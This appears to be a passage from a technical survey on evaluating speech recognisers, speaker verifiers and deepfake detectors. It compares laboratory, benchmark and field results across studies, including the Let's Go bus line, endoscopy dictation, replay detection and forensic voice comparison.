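Speech recognition can be accurate even in loud surroundings. In *Evaluating the Appropriateness of Speech Input in Marine Applications*, Lumsden, Langton and Kondratova tested a speech recogniser on lobster boats in winter 2008, with engine noise of 80 to 100 dB. Based on earlier research, they expected accuracy to drop by 20% to 50%. Eight fishermen entered 79 items each, and the recogniser got 91.1% right at the first attempt. Most of the errors in the navigation commands involved the word "Aft".

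The fishermen read each item off a screen and held down a key while they spoke. The boat noise was real, but the procedure removed hesitations, unexpected requests and doubt about whose turn it was to talk. The study had no laboratory results to compare with yet, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. By contrast, the NYNEX callers showed a gap of 44 points with no difference in SNR.

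In their 2006 study, Raux and colleagues listened to 102 complete calls to the Pittsburgh line and found at least one turn-taking failure in 85% of them, with an average of 3.8 per call. In 52% of calls, the system stopped talking because it mistook a noise or an "uh-huh" for an interruption. In 47%, it failed to reply when it should have, usually because background noise kept it from detecting that the caller had finished.

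About a fifth of the failed calls broke down mainly for such reasons. Even a perfect transcript of the caller's words would not have prevented these failures. A test on separate utterances would not have revealed them either, because someone has already marked where each one starts and ends.

Recognition mattered a great deal in the other failures. Across 586 early calls to Let's Go, the success rate fell almost linearly as WER rose. That relationship may be much weaker for voice agents built on language models. PolyAI's *Is word error rate just a vanity metric?* reports that task success stayed almost flat as meaning-changing errors accumulated, because callers cleared them up in extra turns. PolyAI, which sells such agents, spent a month analysing more than 100,000 turns from live calls. If this is right, developers today should check whether recognition errors make calls longer, as well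 as whether they make them less successful.

### How callers react to a system

In 2005 the Let's Go team tested different opening questions on about 1,000 calls each. When asked "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?", callers spoke for 1.7 seconds on average, and the system could not interpret 32% of their first answers. When asked "What can I do for you?", they spoke for 2.8 seconds on average, and the system could not interpret 53%.

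Dialogue completion did not differ significantly between the first question (54.9%) and the second (51.5%). The system switched to the narrower question after two failures, so most callers recovered. A developer who scored only first answers would have predicted a serious loss from the open question.

Errors also make people speak more slowly and loudly and pronounce each word with exaggerated care, which interface researchers such as Sharon Oviatt call hyperarticulation. In a sample of 991 turns from the first weeks of Let's Go, 10.2% were over-careful in this way and 11.2% were loud. Of the calls in the sample, 57.8% had at least one over-careful turn. After failing to understand something, the system made more errors on over-careful, loud or frustrated turns than on other turns.

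Raux and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since repeated errors also make people frustrated and over-careful. For forecasting, the direction matters less than the association. Suppose a bus-line recogniser misunderstands 20% of first answers. A developer who assumes that second attempts fail equally often will forecast that 4% of callers will be misunderstood twice in a row. If second attempts by these callers fail 40% of the time, because they over-pronounce or because their voices or phones were difficult from the start, the actual figure is 8%.

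Changing a system's prompts can improve service by changing how callers react, and replaying old recordings cannot predict that gain. The Let's Go team noticed that when the system began "Sorry, I didn't catch that", people interrupted straight away and never heard the advice that followed. The team dropped the apology, shortened the prompts and added specific requests, such as asking the caller to speak louder or move somewhere quiet. The system then recovered from 24.1% of misunderstandings on the next turn, up from 19.8%. Dialogue completion rose from 49.7% to 55.2%, although that increase could be due to chance.

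Some callers give up. In the first weeks of Let's Go, 22% of calls ended before the six turns needed to get any timetable information. Other callers hung up in the middle of a difficult conversation and immediately rang again, which turned one enquiry into several calls. Developers therefore have to choose whether to measure task completion by call or by caller. If a caller fails, rings back and succeeds, the completion rate is 50% by call and 100% by caller.

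People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a service. Turunen and colleagues found that the first period of real use differed significantly from later use. NYNEX's callers were all using the automated services for the first time and rarely interrupted them, but Spitz expected that to change with experience. A short field trial with new callers is therefore a better guide to early use of a service than to use after callers have become familiar with it.

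Recorded test audio can't contain these reactions to a new system, so the bus line also needs some live test calls before release, ideally from people who want to catch a bus. Even a small trial would show whether callers understand the opening question, whether they talk over the help message and where they hang up.

### A recogniser for endoscopy

A gain on constructed test speech can still shrink in the field, even though current recognisers are far better than those of 2010. In Gautam's recent comparison of speaker models, for example, the ranking reversed for half of the pairs on live calls. Another example comes from hospitals in China, where Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested a recogniser in three stages, each closer to its place of use (*Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition*, 2026).

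Endoscopists use both hands while examining a patient, so dictation would be useful to them. Yang and colleagues further trained Paraformer, a general Mandarin speech recogniser, on synthesised readings of written endoscopy reports. They trained a second version on the same speech with noise from endoscopy rooms mixed in. The table gives the character error rate, which is WER calculated on Chinese characters instead of words.

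| Test speech | Paraformer | Trained on reports | Trained on reports and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reports with room noise | 9.10% | 3.75% | 3.29% |
| Retrospective: 600 recordings from six endoscopists at one centre | 20.52% | 14.72% | 14.14% |
| Prospective: 300 recordings from five other centres | 16.20% | 14.52% | 14.97% |

The version trained with noise made 64% fewer errors than Paraformer on synthetic speech, 31% fewer in the retrospective test and 8% fewer in the prospective one. Further training therefore helped in all three tests, but the benefit on synthetic speech was about eight times that in the prospective test. The adapted versions' error rates in the retrospective test were within one percentage point of their rates at the new centres, while Paraformer's was more than four points higher than its rate there.

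Of the two adapted versions, the one trained with noise also did slightly better in the first two tests but slightly worse in the third, where the version trained without noise did better at four of the five centres. Yang and colleagues attribute this to recording all their noise at a single centre. The overall difference is less than half a point, and error rates varied so much between recordings that it may well be due to chance. Either way, the earlier tests gave no reliable reason to prefer training with noise.

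Noise was a small part of the difficulty. Adding it to the synthetic speech raised Paraformer's error rate by about one percentage point, from 8.15% to 9.10%. Moving from synthetic speech to real endoscopists raised it by another 11 points, even though the real recordings were less noisy, with an average SNR of about 30 dB compared with 24 dB for the synthetic mixtures. The more likely cause is that doctors don't talk during a procedure the way they write reports. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training speech underrepresented spontaneous talk.

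Much more of the benefit carried over to the prospective test for medical terms, the words that matter most. With the version trained on noise, accuracy on these terms rose from 54.3% to 87.6% in the retrospective test and from 61.6% to 84.2% in the prospective one. That version also beat the other adapted version on this measure at four of the five centres. A hospital would choose a different version depending on which score it used, and accuracy on medical terms is surely the better guide for writing up a lesion.

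The prospective recordings resemble field conditions more than they resemble live service. Each centre contributed exactly ten recordings in each of six categories, such as bowel preparation and polyps, so the mix doesn't reflect how often each category comes up in a working day. The reference transcripts leave out hesitations and abandoned phrases. The recogniser transcribed everything afterwards, so no endoscopist encountered a mistake and had to repeat a sentence. The researchers also connected the recogniser to a language model in a live demonstration, where text appeared about 200 milliseconds after the doctor stopped speaking, but they judged that part only by looking at examples.

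## Many public test sets in place of one matched set

Unlike the developers in these studies, a company that sells a recogniser to thousands of customers doesn't know where it will be used, and privacy rules may keep the company from hearing the customers' audio. Such a company can test on many kinds of speech and average the scores instead of imitating one place. The company hopes that a recogniser that handles audiobooks, lectures and telephone calls will also handle whatever a new customer sends.

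### Five datasets and a collection of videos

The best-known evidence for this approach is *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2020), in which Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained seven recognisers of the same design. They trained five on one public dataset each: newspaper sentences read aloud (Wall Street Journal), TED talks (TED-LIUM), Wikipedia sentences recorded by volunteers (Common Voice), audiobooks (LibriSpeech) and telephone conversations (Switchboard and Fisher). They trained the sixth on all five datasets. The seventh was a copy of the sixth, trained further on speech with added noise and echoes.

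The researchers tested all seven recognisers on all five datasets and on about 75 hours of public social media videos, which represented real-world audio. None of the recognisers had been trained on the videos. The table gives the WER of each recogniser when used with a simple language model, which helps it choose between words. The last column averages WER over three sets of videos of increasing difficulty.

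| Training speech | Average of the five public tests | TED talks | Common Voice | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, with added noise | 5.8% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 20.2% |
| All five | 5.7% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 20.8% |
| TED talks | 15.3% | 6.5% | 28.1% | 27.5% |
| Audiobooks | 12.7% | 9.7% | 22.3% | 30.4% |
| Telephone conversations | 15.4% | 8.9% | 41.8% | 31.9% |
| Common Voice | 22.9% | 34.2% | 13.0% | 57.5% |
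| Newspaper sentences | 38.6% | 28.7% | 62.0% | 61.9% |

Likhomanenko and colleagues concluded that average WER over enough datasets is a good proxy for performance on real-world audio. They tested individual datasets as predictors, but not the average. Calculated from their published scores for seven recognisers, the correlation between average WER on the public datasets and WER on the videos is 0.93 (95% interval about 0.59 to 0.99). The average puts 2 of the 21 pairs of recognisers in the wrong order, and the recognisers in each of those pairs differ by no more than 3 points of WER on the videos.

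The average word error rate (WER) on the public tests was a poor guide to the level of error on the videos. The recogniser trained on all five datasets had a WER of 5.7% on the public tests and 20.8% on the videos. No single correction factor would have worked for every recogniser, because video WER was 3.6 times the public average for that one and 1.6 times for the one trained on newspaper sentences.

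WER on the TED talks alone predicted video WER slightly better than the average, with a correlation of 0.97. In the researchers' own regressions, which covered more versions of the recognisers, WER on TED talks explained 90% of the variation in video WER, compared with only 20% for Common Voice. TED talks may resemble online videos more than the other datasets do. Common Voice was a poor predictor largely because of the recogniser trained on it, which ranked third on Common Voice's test set and sixth on the videos.

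The closest dataset beat the broad average here, but a developer without the video results couldn't have known which dataset that was. Common Voice would have been a reasonable guess, since its speakers and recording quality vary widely. Averaging protected against that mistake with very little loss of accuracy.

An average over public test sets doesn't measure performance in conditions that none of the sets contain. Training with added noise and echoes barely changed the average WER on the public sets, from 6.6% to 6.8% without a language model. A developer looking only at that average would have had no reason to keep the training, but it cut WER from 56.9% to 51.7% on CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in homes through distant microphones.

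The videos were also recordings, and nobody was using the recognisers' output, so the study doesn't measure field performance in a live service. This matters little for captioning, because the people in a video don't react to its captions, but it matters a great deal for a telephone line. The seven recognisers, which are now obsolete, differed only in their training, so the results don't show whether the average would rank recognisers of different designs correctly. *ASR in German* (2022), which tested six recognisers on thirteen datasets, found similar problems when recognisers were tested on speech from a dataset they hadn't been trained on.

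### What an average assumes

Aksënova and colleagues at Google describe what a broad collection of tests should contain. They list the main uses of speech recognition, such as dictation, voice search, voicemail, meetings and television. Within each use, they want the tests to vary in terminology, speaking speed, surroundings and audio encoding. The popular datasets are an odd selection by this standard. They point out that LibriSpeech tests the transcription of audiobooks, which few people need because an audiobook normally starts out as a text. Aksënova and colleagues didn't test existing models, as *ASR4REAL* (2021) notes, so their proposal is a plan more than evidence.

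They also warn that a single average is too coarse to describe accuracy for a varied population. In their example, three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the users. One recogniser has WERs of 6.5%, 13.9% and 19.3% on the three groups, and another has 8.9%, 11.4% and 12.4%. Both average 10%, but a customer whose users all came from the smallest group would get about a third fewer errors from the second recogniser.

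Averaging test sets with equal weights therefore amounts to guessing that each kind of speech is equally common in deployment, even if nobody intends that. The Facebook average would suit a hypothetical service in which a fifth of the speech is newspaper sentences and another fifth is audiobooks. It is also little help in explaining why a recogniser fails. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) argues that natural recordings may reflect average real-world performance, but don't show which kinds of noise or distortion a recogniser handles badly, because nobody controlled those conditions.

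Adding more kinds of speech to a test doesn't help if the score gives too little weight to the words that matter. In *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) tested seven current recognisers on Chinese and English clips containing names, products and technical terms. Overall error rates ranged from 5.31% to 12.91%, but the recognisers got 13.61% to 33.81% of the key phrases wrong. Wei and Zhao chose the clips partly based on how models had performed, so the clips may have been unusually hard. On a smaller set chosen without reference to any model, the recognisers still got 10.65% to 27.31% of the key phrases wrong.

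### Commercial recognisers on real calls

Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *WER we are and WER we think we are*, argued that published scores greatly overstate how well recognisers handle ordinary conversation. They tested three commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations (2.2 hours of speech) and on two public sets of telephone conversations. Legal constraints kept them from describing the recognisers in detail.

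| Test speech | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 | Recogniser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real call-centre conversations | 17.9% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| CallHome (friends and family) | 17.7% | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| Switchboard (strangers given a topic) | 11.6% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The best published WERs at the time were about 9% on CallHome and 5% on Switchboard, so the recognisers' error rates on real calls were two to four times the published ones. But their error rates on the public sets were also about twice the published ones. Szymański and colleagues explain that researchers usually score speech already cut into utterances, with a language model built for that dataset, whereas they submitted five-minute stretches of audio, as a customer might. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training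 data, which is another reason to distrust the published Switchboard scores.

When the same three recognisers ran in the same way, their results on CallHome predicted each one's WER on the real calls to within 0.7 points and ranked them correctly. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on published scores, but weaker evidence against running one's own tests on public recordings.

The forecast would have been less accurate for any one business. Recogniser 3's WER ranged from 13.7% on one kind of insurance call to 21.0% on travel bookings. The researchers suggest the bookings contained more dates, prices, places and company names. A bus line's calls are probably more like the travel bookings than the insurance calls.

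### Public tests as targets

Adding more public test sets gives less protection if developers tune their systems to all of them. Lebryk and colleagues found that leading models reproduced VoxPopuli's transcript mistakes, and that some models changed their spelling to suit the test. "Mr" and "Mister" sound the same, but VoxPopuli's transcripts always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always use "Mister". Six of the 11 models matched each collection's spelling significantly more often than random switching would. This matching would raise a model's score on both collections, and therefore its average.

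Lebryk and colleagues recommend that developers report results mainly on private test sets. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the leaderboard now has private English datasets with scripted and conversational speech in several accents, but its default average still includes only the public datasets.

### Two recent benchmarks

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, from the voice technology company Hume AI, tested 40 speech recognisers on four private datasets: accented speech, emotional speech, speech over noise or music, and two-person conversation. The first three use clips from online videos, and the fourth uses conversations recorded on Hume's own platform. The datasets cover known difficulties but don't reproduce the mix of speech in any particular service.

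ElevenLabs Scribe came first on three of the four datasets but third on conversation, where its WER was 7.32%, behind Qwen3-ASR-1.7B at 6.45% and Google's Chirp 3 at 7.05%. Scribe also had the lowest average over the four, 6.72% against Qwen3's 7.43%. That order depends on weighting the datasets equally. If the other three kinds of speech remain equally common, Qwen3 has a lower average than Scribe once conversation makes up more than about 59% of the total, as it surely does for a company that transcribes meetings.

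Error rates also varied with the type of background sound within the datasets. Across all the recognisers, the median WER was 4.84% with music in the background and 20.45% with noise such as traffic or a crowd. CrisperWhisper's WER was 7.33% with music and 57.20% with noise. A developer who saw only a single score for "background audio" would badly misjudge how CrisperWhisper would do on a bus. The paper reports no comparison with live use, so it doesn't establish whether any of the four rankings, or their average, predicts field performance.

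*EVA-Bench* tests complete voice agents in live conversations with simulated callers who speak in synthetic voices. Its 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, computer support and human resources in healthcare, and focus on tasks people tend to phone about, such as changing a flight. Seven reviewers checked 50 of the airline conversations and found that every simulated caller sounded human, said plausible things and kept to the assigned goal.

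The researchers ran 12 agents on all the scenarios with clean audio, then repeated 90 scenarios with a French accent, with café noise and with both. For agents that transcribe speech before acting on it, average task completion fell by 10 points with the accent, 10 with the noise and 19 with both. Agents that process speech directly stayed within 5 points of their clean-audio score on average, even with both.

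The main paper gives these drops but not the order of the agents in each condition. The drops are large enough that they could separate agents with similar scores on clean audio. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which processes speech directly, completed 73.9% of tasks with clean audio, and a transcribing agent that combines Scribe with Gemini 3 Flash completed 73.6%. If each lost the average amount for its type, GPT-Realtime-1.5 would lead by about 14 points with accent and noise together. The real gap may be much smaller, because some transcribing agents were far more robust than others.

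The choice of outcome changed the ranking even more. The agent with the highest pass rate for accuracy, at 50.4%, passed on user experience in only 0.7% of conversations, mainly because it was slow to reply.

*EVA-Bench* includes only one accent and one kind of noise. The accented caller also had a different voice from the usual one, which may explain part of the accent's apparent effect. The simulated callers don't systematically interrupt, and they may hesitate less than people do. The researchers acknowledge assuming that simulated callers are a valid substitute for real ones, and they used no recordings of real callers. That assumption needs checking, since even human volunteers picked the wrong winner in the Spoken Dialog Challenge.

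### When breadth should beat closeness

Szymański and colleagues' results give a small example of the trade-off. If a developer had used the two public telephone sets to forecast WER on the study's call-centre conversations, the forecast would have been too low on average by 0.5 points using CallHome alone, 6.8 points using Switchboard alone, and 3.6 points using the average of the two. If the developer had good reason to think that the calls resembled CallHome, they should have ignored Switchboard. Without knowing which set was closer, they could have averaged the two, accepting a moderate error to avoid the risk of a large one.

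Testing on many public datasets is therefore the better choice for a recogniser that will go to many different customers, or to a single customer whose audio the developer can't hear or describe. It is more useful for choosing a system than for forecasting its error rate, and it helps only if at least one dataset contains the conditions that turn out to matter.

The separate scores are more useful than their average. If one recogniser scores best on every dataset, the developer can choose it with some confidence without knowing the mix of speech in the field. If the best recogniser changes from one dataset to another, as it does between Scribe and Qwen3, the developer at least knows to find out which of those kinds of speech the customer has. Developers can make the same check across noise levels with the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard.

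A developer who knows the place and can record there should give most weight to a matched test set. For the bus line, public test sets can narrow forty recognisers to four or five with little effort, and the developer can then run those on real calls. Large developers also use both kinds of test. For example, the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) covers public benchmarks and internal test sets from industry. The bus line should keep using a few of the public sets after launch, because a recogniser that does well on this year's callers but badly on every other kind of speech may do badly when the callers change.

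## Speaker verification and audio detection in new places

Some audio systems make a yes-or-no decision instead of producing a transcript. A speaker verifier checks whether a caller is the enrolled person they claim to be, and other systems detect fake voices or a device's wake word. As with a speech recogniser, their test recordings need to match the voices, rooms and devices of the deployment environment. The developer also has to allow for how frequently the correct answer is yes, because such cases are often rare.

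### How rare the true cases are

Suppose the bus line starts selling tickets to account holders who identify themselves by voice, and its developer adds a detector for fake voices. The detector catches 95% of fakes and raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine calls. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of calls that are fake, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For 100,000 calls:

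| | Fake calls | Genuine calls | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 50,000 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| Service with one fake in 1,000 calls | 100 | 99,900 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but in the service about ten in every eleven people it flags are genuine customers.

A test set with only one fake in 1,000 calls, as in the field, would have very few fakes to test on. The developer can instead measure h and f separately and put the field's value of p into the formula, which is importance weighting with two kinds of input. The test still needs many genuine calls. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. If a developer sees no false alarms in n independent calls, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is this low takes roughly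 3,200 genuine calls with no false alarms.

Equal error rate (EER), the usual score for these systems, does not account for rarity. A detector with an EER of 5%, run at the equal-error threshold, would have a precision of under 2% in this service. The formula also holds only if h and f stay the same in the field, and they often don't.

### Replayed speech in unfamiliar rooms

In a replay attack, someone plays a recording of the enrolled person to the microphone. A loudspeaker sends out sound in a different pattern than a human mouth does, and a device with several microphones can pick up some of the difference. Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, used delay-and-sum beamforming to measure how much sound arrived from each of 3,731 directions, then gave the resulting map to a small neural network.

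The recordings came from ReMASC, a public dataset of 55 speakers recorded outdoors, in two rooms and in a moving vehicle. In one experiment, all four places appeared in both the training and the test data. In the other, the researchers trained on three places and tested on the fourth. The table gives the EER first for a familiar place, then for an unfamiliar one. M-ALRAD is an earlier detector by the same researchers, and TECC is another team's method based on hand-designed sound features.

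| Detector | Outdoors | Quiet study room | Lounge | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic maps | 13.9% → 27.1% | 19.2% → 41.6% | 11.9% → 28.3% | 21.7% → 43.2% |
| M-ALRAD | 8.1% → 13.8% | 5.8% → 20.3% | 7.5% → 15.1% | 14.0% → 24.2% |
| TECC | 13.4% → 26.8% | 27.9% → 35.4% | 10.3% → 31.8% | 9.1% → 50.0% |

The EER of the acoustic maps was 11.9–21.7% in familiar places and 27.1–43.2% in unfamiliar ones. M-ALRAD had the lowest EER outdoors and in both rooms, whether or not the place was familiar. In the vehicle, TECC was the best of the six methods when it had trained on recordings from there but no better than chance when it hadn't, so a carmaker that tested only in the vehicle used for training would have chosen TECC.

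Part of the rise in errors may come from less training data, since leaving out a place removes its recordings. ReMASC also contains 45,472 replayed clips and only 9,240 genuine ones. A real service would receive far more genuine speech than replays, so ReMASC is least informative about false alarms, the errors that matter most in such a service.

Simulation could cover more rooms without recording in each one, but low error rates on simulated audio may not carry over to real recordings. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, trained M-ALRAD and two extended versions entirely on simulated recordings, then tested them on real recordings from ReMASC. With a six-microphone device, one extended version had an EER of 8.9% on simulated test recordings, compared with 19.2% on real ones from the lounge, 39.9% outdoors, 56.7% in the vehicle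 and 61.8% in the study room. No version did reliably better than chance in the study room.

The researchers consider talker position the most likely reason for the failure in the study room. Every simulated talker was within 10 degrees of straight ahead, but people in the study room spoke from widely varying positions. In the lounge, positions were fixed, but the lounge was also noisy and the study room quiet, so the effects of position and noise can't be separated. The researchers also checked the simulation's realism by comparing maps of simulated and real sound, and found similar patterns. They made that comparison only for the lounge, where the simulated training had worked best.

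### Speaker verification in eleven scenarios

Researchers usually test speaker verifiers on VoxCeleb, a collection of English speech from media recordings. One recent system has an EER of just 0.14% on its best-known list of comparisons. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, tested 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings from 16 sources. They grouped the pairs into 11 scenarios:

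- different languages
- very short clips
- different kinds of programme
- accents and dialects
- ordinary media speech, including VoxCeleb
- different devices or channels
- speaking styles such as whispering and Lombard speech
- distance from the microphone
- noise and reverberation
- overlapping talkers
- recordings made years apart

The best system had an average EER of 9.96% across the scenarios. Across all 18 systems, the average EER was 27.4% for different kinds of programme and 24.8% for accents and dialects.

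How systems rank on VoxCeleb can be a very poor guide to how they rank elsewhere. The rank correlation between one VoxCeleb list and CN-Celeb, a comparable collection of Chinese media speech, was only 0.13 (95% interval about −0.36 to 0.56). For short clips from the two collections, it was 0.22. Other rankings carried over well, with a correlation of 0.94 between two sets of recordings made years apart. Shangguan and colleagues compared rankings only within scenarios, so their results don't show, for example, how well VoxCeleb predicts rankings in noise.

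Training data explain part of the disagreement. The 14 systems with VoxCeleb in their training data had an average EER of 2.2% on VoxCeleb's media speech and 16.1% on CN-Celeb's. A system trained on CN-Celeb had an EER of 8.2% on VoxCeleb and 7.5% on CN-Celeb. Two systems of the same design, CAMPPlus, also differed in their strengths. Across kinds of programme, the one trained on a large Chinese collection had an EER of 16.9%, against 29.6% for the one trained on VoxCeleb. In noise and reverberation, the VoxCeleb-trained system did better, with an EER of 6.5% against 23.5%.

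On VoxCeleb speech, shortening clips from three seconds to half a second raised the average EER from 4.7% to 31.2%. This may help explain why ECAPA-TDNN was no better than chance on live calls in Gautam's comparison, which used less than a second of speech.

*OpenSVBench* resampled its 11 scenarios 10,000 times, and the system that ranked first overall came first in 84% of the samples. The benchmark is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, although its recordings come from public collections and none of its results come from a live service.

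The benchmark also reports a cost that takes rarity into account:

cost = 0.05 × miss rate + 0.95 × false-alarm rate

This assumes that 5% of comparisons involve the same speaker, which might suit a search for one person in a large archive. On the bus line's ticket service, nearly all callers would be who they say they are, so the assumed share should be closer to 95%. The choice can affect the ranking, as the systems ranked second and third by average EER swap places under this cost. The benchmark also sets each system's threshold to minimise its cost on the test data, whereas a live service has to set its threshold without the correct answers.

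### Fake speech collected from circulation

Fake-speech detectors show some of the largest drops in performance from standard benchmarks to audio from real use. Many are trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes come from speech generators built in 2018 or earlier. *AUDDT* (2025) examined 31 collections of fake audio and found that only three consisted of fakes that had circulated in the real world.

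*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 56.5 hours of audio that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on the free checking site TrueMedia.org. It scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Circulated in 2024 | Circulated, after further training on such clips |
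|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The last column comes from the 40% of the data that the researchers kept out of training. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%.

These clips are probably harder to classify than most audio online, because people often submitted them when unsure whether they were real. The labels also probably favour the commercial detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. When no reliable source settled whether a clip was fake, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

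Detectors also did badly on a newer collection. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, gathered 28.4 hours of real and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. All 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50%. XLSR+AASIST, which had the lowest EER on ASVspoof 2019 (0.15%), ranked tenth on the new collection with 49.4%.

Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between the 11 detectors' EERs on ASVspoof 2019 and on the new collection is −0.06. For In-the-Wild, an earlier collection of circulated English clips, the correlation with the new collection is little better, at 0.10. But all the detectors were so close to chance on the new collection that there was hardly any real ranking to predict.

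Li and colleagues also trained XLSR+AASIST on eight different datasets, which gave a wider spread of results. Across the eight versions, results on the new collection have a correlation of −0.26 with results on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.60 with results on In-the-Wild. Eight versions are too few for a firm conclusion, but older circulated material seems to be a better guide than the laboratory benchmark.

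The results also show that a detector with a good EER can still fail. On In-the-Wild, XLSR+AASIST had an EER of 7.25%, so a well-chosen threshold would have made it about 93% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 56%, presumably because its threshold suited the old benchmark and not the new clips.

Accuracy can instead overstate performance when the cases to be detected are uncommon. The version trained on ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark, was 74.9% accurate on the *ML-ITW* clips. Labelling every clip genuine would have been 74.1% accurate, because only about a quarter of the clips were fake.

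Training on audio that matches the deployment environment helps a lot in that environment. *Fake Speech Wild* (Xie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collected 254 hours of audio from four media platforms. Adding part of this collection to public training data gave an average EER of 3.54% across the paper's evaluation sets. A detector that Li and colleagues trained on the collection alone had an EER of 36.8% on the *ML-ITW* clips and 49.5% on ASVspoof 2019.

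The latest figures, from November 2026, come from a company that sells a detector. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports results on a balanced test set from a public leaderboard run by the firm Podonos. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download were between 48% and 63% accurate, and one of them labelled every clip fake. The company that sells the detector would benefit if free detectors looked poor, but the figures agree with those from universities.

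### Fakes made after release

Bus engine noise doesn't change in response to the recogniser, but people who make fake audio can switch to a new speech generator at any time. A sample of past fakes can therefore never fully match future ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that even Deepfake-Eval-2024 has no samples from several speech generators released in 2024 and 2025.

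In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) measured how newer generators affect detection, using 54 generators from the past eight years grouped by when a public collection had added them. Without further training, their largest detector had an EER of 0.40% on the oldest group and 6.42% on the newest. The table shows its EER on the newest group after further training on different amounts of fake speech, each matched with an equal amount of real speech.

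| Source of the added fakes | Half an hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest group | 6.38% | 6.39% | 5.92% | 3.99% |
| Second-newest group | 6.37% | 5.64% | 3.22% | 1.52% |
| Newest group | 6.35% | 5.36% | 2.23% | 0.57% |

Eight hours of recent fakes largely restored the detector's performance, even when they came from different generators than the test fakes. Half an hour made almost no difference. A developer can roughly estimate how much performance the current detector will lose by next year by testing last year's detector on fakes that appeared this year.

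Without labels, a developer can still monitor whether incoming audio is moving away from the training data, but this drift doesn't necessarily mean more errors. On one set of synthetic speech, Wang and colleagues' largest detector made no errors, even though the newer generators produced clearly higher drift readings. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) compares each recording with both the genuine and the fake speech used in training. This comparison led to far fewer undetected fakes, but it also showed that genuine speech drifts, which makes an alarm harder to interpret.

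### Validation for a single court case

Forensic voice comparison takes matching further than product testing usually does. An examiner compares a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening call, with a recording of a known person. The result is a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of the evidence if the speakers are the same / probability of the evidence if they are different

The second probability depends on who else might have been speaking, which examiners call the relevant population. The court combines the ratio with the other evidence:

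odds before × LR = odds after

This keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the rarity of true cases. In the bus line example, an alarm is 95 times as likely from a fake call as from a genuine one. The odds that a call is fake therefore rise from 1 to 999 before an alarm to 95 to 999 after it, which is the same 9% probability calculated earlier.

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check a voice comparison system for a particular case. The examiner runs the system on many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. One recording in each pair should reflect the conditions of the unknown speaker's recording in the case, and the other should reflect those of the known speaker's. For example, if the unknown speaker called from a mobile phone in a noisy street and the police recorded the suspect in an interview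 room, each test pair should have one recording from each of those conditions. The speakers should represent the relevant population, and none should appear in the system's training data.

The recommended score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × (average of log2(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log2(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs)

A system that always gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1 gives the court no information, and its log-likelihood-ratio cost is exactly 1. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. An LR of 100 adds only 0.01 to the total for same-speaker pairs if the speakers are the same, but 6.7 to the total for different-speaker pairs if they are different. Each total is then divided by the number of pairs. The examiner should also distrust a result far outside the range seen in validation. If the test pairs gave ratios from 1/1,000 to 100 and the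 case gives 10,000, something has probably gone wrong.

Morrison and colleagues note that one system may be better than another in some conditions and worse in others. They offer no formula for deciding whether the test data are close enough to the case. The examiner has to make a subjective judgement, tell the court so, and describe the data in enough detail that another expert could disagree. An examiner who can't find suitable data should stop, a rule product developers rarely follow.

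Other practitioners object to treating one approach as the only acceptable one. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* defends testing the competence of human experts who compare voices by listening and measurement. Validation shows how a system performs on test pairs, but not whether it was right in a particular case. Courts seldom learn for certain who was speaking, so it is hard to check how well these results predict accuracy in casework.

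### What a representative sample can hide

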